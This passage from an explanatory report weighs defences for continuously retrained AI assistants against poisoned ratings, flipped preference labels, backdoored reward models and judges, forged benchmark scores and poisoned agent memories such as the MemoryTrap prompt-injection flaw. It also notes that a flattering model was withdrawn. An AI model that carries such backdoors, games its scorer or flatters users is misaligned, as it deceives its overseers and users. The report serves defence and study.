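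Suppliers can also sign their data digitally. A valid signature shows that a file came from the holder of the supplier's key and that nobody has altered it since. This would expose tampering by attackers who had reached the data but not the key, but it wouldn't expose a dishonest annotator, because the supplier signs that person's labels along with everyone else's.

Tools need similar checks. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers offer agents a directory of vetted tools and let customers add others, which they can first try in an isolated environment without real data. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK* that agents should rely on cryptographic proof of a tool's origin, because a tool whose description fits the task may still be malicious. For example, models sometimes invent plausible names for software packages, and an attacker can register those names in advance.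 Proof of origin would help only if the agent also had a list of trusted origins, and a strict list would block many useful new tools.

### Training that tolerates flipped labels

If poisoned preference pairs get through, the training method may still limit their effect. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, published in October 2026, proposes a version of DPO that doesn't try to identify which labels an attacker has flipped. It relies on the earlier finding that, in a simplified model, flipping pair $i$ shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, $\beta d_i$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two answers' features. The defender can therefore calculate each pair's potential impact before training:

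$$s_i=\beta\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

Flipping a label reverses the direction of $d_i$ but keeps its length, so a pair gets the same score whether its label is honest or flipped. The basic method, trimming, deletes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Either version can include a penalty that grows as the model's parameters move away from those of the earlier model.

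The method comes with a guarantee, which rests on three assumptions. The model must score each answer as a weighted sum of fixed features, training must stay within a limited distance of the starting weights, and the attacker must flip no more than $K$ labels. For any such attack on $N$ pairs, the gradient after trimming then differs from the gradient of ordinary DPO on honest data by at most

$$\frac{S_K+K\delta}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K},$$

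where $S_K$ is the sum of the $K$ highest scores and $\delta$ is the next highest. The first part covers the honest information that trimming throws away, and the second covers flips among the remaining pairs. This also limits how far the final weights can drift from the honest result, however long training lasts.

The guarantee doesn't prove that trimming helps, because by the same reasoning $K$ flips can shift the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most $S_K/N$, which is never larger than the limit for trimming. The actual error may be far below either limit, so the case for trimming depends on experiments.

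The main experiment used 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit, and each attack flipped 30 per cent of the labels. The researchers call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The table shows how far each trained model's choices among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on honest data.

| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips of the highest-scoring pairs | Flips chosen to reach a target |
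|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Ordinary DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Older method for random labelling errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Older method for shifting preferences | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trimming works very well against an attacker who flips exactly the pairs that trimming deletes. Against an attacker with a particular goal, it did worse than ordinary DPO, because it removed only 42 per cent of the flipped pairs, along with many honest ones. Most of the improvement against that attack came from the penalty, and an older method designed for a different problem did slightly better still. The method for random errors was the best against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, which shows how badly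 a defence can fail when its assumptions are wrong.

Even without an attack, the penalty moved the model further from the honest result (0.069) than random flips of 30 per cent of the labels did under ordinary DPO (0.041). In smaller tests on three datasets, with 5 per cent of labels flipped, every method with the penalty did worse than ordinary DPO. Few outsiders could flip even 5 per cent of a large company's labels, so the defence may often do more damage than the attack. A backdoor could be an exception, because it can be serious while barely changing the average that these tests measure.

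A company would also have to choose $K$ without knowing how many labels an attacker had flipped. The researchers chose it by comparing results with an honestly trained model, which a real defender wouldn't have. For trimming without the penalty, the best setting in eight of nine runs was zero, which means not trimming at all. None of the experiments trained a full language model. The main models had only 384 adjustable numbers, though a small neural network gave similar results.

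### Why robust averages fail on rare topics

Robust averaging combines ratings so that a few extreme ones can't dominate. Suppose 91 honest accounts give an answer 2 out of 10, and ten hostile accounts give it 10. The ordinary average rises to 2.8, but the median, the middle rating, is still 2. It stays at 2 as long as most of the accounts rating that answer are honest.

A hostile group can be a tiny minority overall and still have a majority on one topic. If Heron receives a million honest ratings per cycle and one in 100,000 concerns a little-used software library, only ten honest ratings cover that library. An attacker who submits 11 ratings, about 0.001 per cent of the total, controls the median for that library. With a cap of five ratings per account, the attacker needs only three accounts.

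Averaging over all topics at once doesn't solve the problem. A method that discards whatever looks unusual would discard the 10 honest ratings along with the 11 hostile ones, and Heron would learn nothing about the library. The maker could instead wait until, say, 50 long-standing accounts had rated answers about it. That would make the attack slower and more expensive, but also delay improvements for people who use rare libraries, perhaps indefinitely.

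For rare topics that affect security, the maker would do better not to rely on user ratings. An ordinary code scanner can detect a missing certificate check even if many users approve of the code. Where no program can judge the answer, a paid expert can do so, but this is practical only for a small number of topics.

### Keeping the release test separate

A company that trains on poisoned ratings will get reassuring results if it also tests on them. The test data needs to come from a source that the attacker can't easily reach, such as specialists whom the company pays to write and grade tasks. Setting aside a random fifth of accounts for testing doesn't help much, because about four of the attacker's 20 accounts would land in the test group and the test data would contain roughly the same share of poison as the training data.

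The same reasoning applies to judges. Suppose each judge has a 10 per cent chance of being blind to a given trick. If the company uses one judge for both training and release, the trick has a 10 per cent chance of getting through both. If it uses two judges whose weaknesses are unrelated, the chance is 1 per cent. If the second judge is blind to half of the tricks that the first is blind to, the chance is 5 per cent.

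A second judge bought from another supplier may still have the same weaknesses as the first, since the trick that Liu and colleagues' model learned also worked on another developer's models. A different kind of check, such as a program that inspects the finished files, is less likely to share a language model's blind spots. The company should also avoid buying its practice environments and its release tests from the same firm, because one dishonest employee or faulty template could then affect both.

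Separation costs money, and the company has to leave some of its best data out of training. Separation also doesn't fix a bad test, so the company still has to attack and patch its scorer repeatedly, as BenchJack's developers did. If it suspects its judge has a backdoor, it may need to replace the judge or merge it with another model.

### Hidden tests and searches for planted behaviour

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to tailor poisoned data to them, or for a model to find the answers online. But a hidden test finds a backdoor only if it happens to contain the trigger. If the trigger occurs in a share $f$ of ordinary prompts, the chance that a test of $n$ prompts contains it is

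$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

For a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts has a chance of about 10 per cent.

A hidden test also becomes less reliable the more often it is used. A five-hour cycle produces 144 checkpoints in 30 days. If none of them is a real improvement and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, about seven would pass. Training then builds on whatever accidental features helped them pass, so the company has to keep writing new questions.

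A more active defence is to search for planted behaviour. The company can give the old and new checkpoints the same prompts and inspect the answers that changed most, which is sensible for a small update. It can also try likely triggers and scan the generated code for known flaws. However, it may not know what to look for, and in Roesner and Kohno's experiments, only a test designed for the planted flaw reduced it substantially.

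Another defence examines the reward model's internal activity. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that reverse their preference when a prompt contains a trigger word. The researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The trigger activates an unusual set of features, so a simple classifier can detect it. Suppressing those features can restore the original preference without retraining.

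This method substantially reduced wrong preferences in the researchers' tests on harmful and false answers. But they found the features by comparing normal inputs with inputs that already contained the trigger. A company that had such examples would already know a great deal about the attack, so the method is better suited to repairing a known backdoor than to discovering one.

### How much time do the checks take?

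Checks that take hours are a serious burden when a new checkpoint is due every five hours. The table gives illustrative figures for a company that can run 100 tests at once.

| Check | Assumption | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test set | 500 tasks, 10 minutes each | 50 minutes |
| Search for planted behaviour | 20,000 prompts, 1 minute each | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Staged release | 1% of users for one day | 24 hours |
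| Ability to roll back | Old checkpoints and data records in storage | None until the company needs it |

More computers would shorten the first two checks but not a staged release, in which a small group of users gets the new version first, because people need time to notice and report problems.

Staged release works best for common faults. If the first group has 10,000 sessions in a day, a fault that affects one session in 1,000 will appear about ten times. A backdoor that activates once in a million sessions has a 1 per cent chance of appearing that day, and the affected user may not recognise it.

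A one-day stage lasts nearly five training cycles. The company can either release less often or keep training every five hours on answers from an older checkpoint, which Cursor's engineers expect to make training harder and riskier. As a compromise, the company could give frequent updates only to volunteers and release a version to everyone else after the volunteers have used it for several days. Attackers could volunteer too, but the company would have more time to catch any harmful changes before they reached most users.

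Rollback limits the damage from faults that get past other defences, but restoring old weights is often easier than the rest of the recovery. If Heron's maker discovers a poisoned checkpoint after three days, 14 later checkpoints may have been trained from it. The maker has to return to the last clean checkpoint, remove the poisoned data and repeat the training. Without provenance records, it may also have to discard three days of honest feedback.

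### Controlling what an agent learns

Restoring old weights doesn't remove a bad lesson from an agent's memory. This matters for products already in use. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), published by the security non-profit OWASP, describes MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco found in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The flaw could turn a routine developer task into a persistent prompt injection.

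The simplest safeguard is to hold each new lesson in a temporary store until someone has reviewed it. If Heron produces 500 lessons a day and each takes three minutes to review, the work takes 25 hours a day and requires about three full-time reviewers. They need to see the original trajectory as well as the lesson, because extraction can hide the signs of an attack. Reviewers can also become careless. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who passively click through approval requests may create only an illusion of oversight.

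Automatic screening is cheaper, but the evidence for it is weak. Kiteworks' *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that an OWASP tool for checking what agents store detected 92.5 per cent of attacks. According to *Stop AI agents from being weaponized through their own memory (OWASP)*, the test used 40 hand-picked examples, so the tool would have missed three. Such a small test is little guide to how the tool would perform against attackers who study its public detection rules. Screening for malicious text also does little against true but misleading lessons, such as those in Obsessive Experience Poisoning. The tool can also save and restore earlier copies of the memory, which may be more useful because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack in advance.

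A company can also limit where a lesson applies. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* recommends separating memories by user and customer, and letting unverified ones expire. A poisoned lesson from one payroll project then wouldn't affect another company's work, but Heron would have to relearn many useful lessons. Each lesson should include the conditions under which it was right, and the maker can test it on similar cases where it should not apply. Testing new security rules this way made Noor and Jiang's agent refuse far fewer legitimate requests.

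Developers can enforce stricter limits outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a program and runs it in a separate interpreter. The interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security rules, so a hidden instruction can't override them by influencing the model. A similar rule could keep text from web pages out of Heron's standing instructions, but it would also exclude good advice from documentation.

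The Forum also discusses a proposal that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send messages out. Under this rule, a poisoned lesson could still cause mistakes, but attackers would find it harder to use one to leak data. But many assistants need all three to be useful. An email assistant, for instance, reads strangers' messages, searches the inbox and sends replies.

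Finally, the maker needs to be able to trace and delete a lesson, because a lesson can outlast the trajectory it came from. Heron's maker would have to record which trajectories contributed to each skill, then rebuild the affected skills without the bad trajectories. If Heron had already used a bad skill in sessions that later became training data, the maker would have to trace those sessions too.

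### What do official guidance and the law require?

Most official guidance on these loops is voluntary. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives companies a shared vocabulary for attacks and discusses the limits of existing defences, but it doesn't set requirements. Although NIST planned to update it every year, the March 2025 edition appears to be the latest, with a corrected file from April 2025 and a note in June about a further error. The taxonomy reserves "poisoning" for attacks on training, so it fits poisoned ratings and datasets better than corrupted memories.

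OWASP's list of ten risks for AI agents, published in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025), fills part of that gap. FINOS, a financial-software foundation, calls it the 2026 edition in its guide *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The risks include memory and context poisoning, compromised suppliers, errors that spread between automated systems, and polished explanations that mislead human reviewers. None is specifically about retraining a model on its users' feedback.

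The closest match for data intake is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published in May 2025. It covers risks from data suppliers, maliciously altered data and data that changes over time, and recommends provenance records and digital signatures. These measures suit purchased datasets well but do less against a real user who gives dishonest ratings, because the record of where those ratings came from is accurate.

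Only the EU's AI Act will make this kind of protection a legal duty, and only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. High-risk systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. A further clause, summarised by the data-security company Securiti, requires measures, where appropriate, against the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components.

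The law thus treats accidental feedback loops and deliberate attacks separately. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly discusses feedback loops as a source of natural rather than adversarial changes in data. In continuous training, the two can be hard to tell apart because an attacker may use the same loop that causes accidental bias. It is also unclear whether someone who rates answers dishonestly from an ordinary account counts as an "unauthorised" outsider, though the clause on poisoned data may cover the attack anyway.

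These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A system that retrains every few hours could lose this exemption if its routine updates together count as a significant change in design. A coding assistant like Heron would usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

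### The defences compared

| Defence | Attacks it addresses | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each account's influence | Dishonest ratings, votes and kept edits | Cost calculations and experience with spam | False accounts, or one account active over many cycles |
| Provenance records and signatures | Tampering with purchased data; slow recovery | Follows from how they work; little direct testing | An honest record of dishonest labels |
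| Content filters | Conventional poisoned examples | Caught every sample in one standard backdoor dataset | Phantom Transfer |
| Robust DPO | Flipped preference labels | Tests on very small models with up to 30% of labels flipped | Plain trimming made a targeted attack worse; the penalty can cost more than a small attack |
| Robust averaging | A hostile minority among many raters | Mathematical argument | Rare topics where attackers are the majority |
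| Separate data, judge and supplier for release | Poison or tricks that fool the training signal | Calculation; committees of different judges resisted injected instructions better | Blind spots that different models share |
| Model merging | A backdoor in a judge | One trigger type and 80 test prompts | Needs the weights of two related models |
| Repeated attack and repair of benchmarks | Forged scores | Cut hackable tasks to under 10% on four benchmarks | An agent and scorer that share one environment |
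| Hidden tests | Training on test questions; answers found online | Reasoning about access to the questions | Triggers that the test doesn't contain; overuse |
| Search for planted behaviour | Known flaws and suspected triggers | A targeted benchmark reduced or removed a planted flaw | The defender must know what to look for |
| Staged release and rollback | Faults that users notice | OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days | Rare backdoors; lessons stored outside the weights |
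| Review, limits and tracing for lessons | Poisoned memories and skills | Testing rules on legitimate requests restored much of an agent's usefulness | Summaries that hide the attack; careless approval; missing records |
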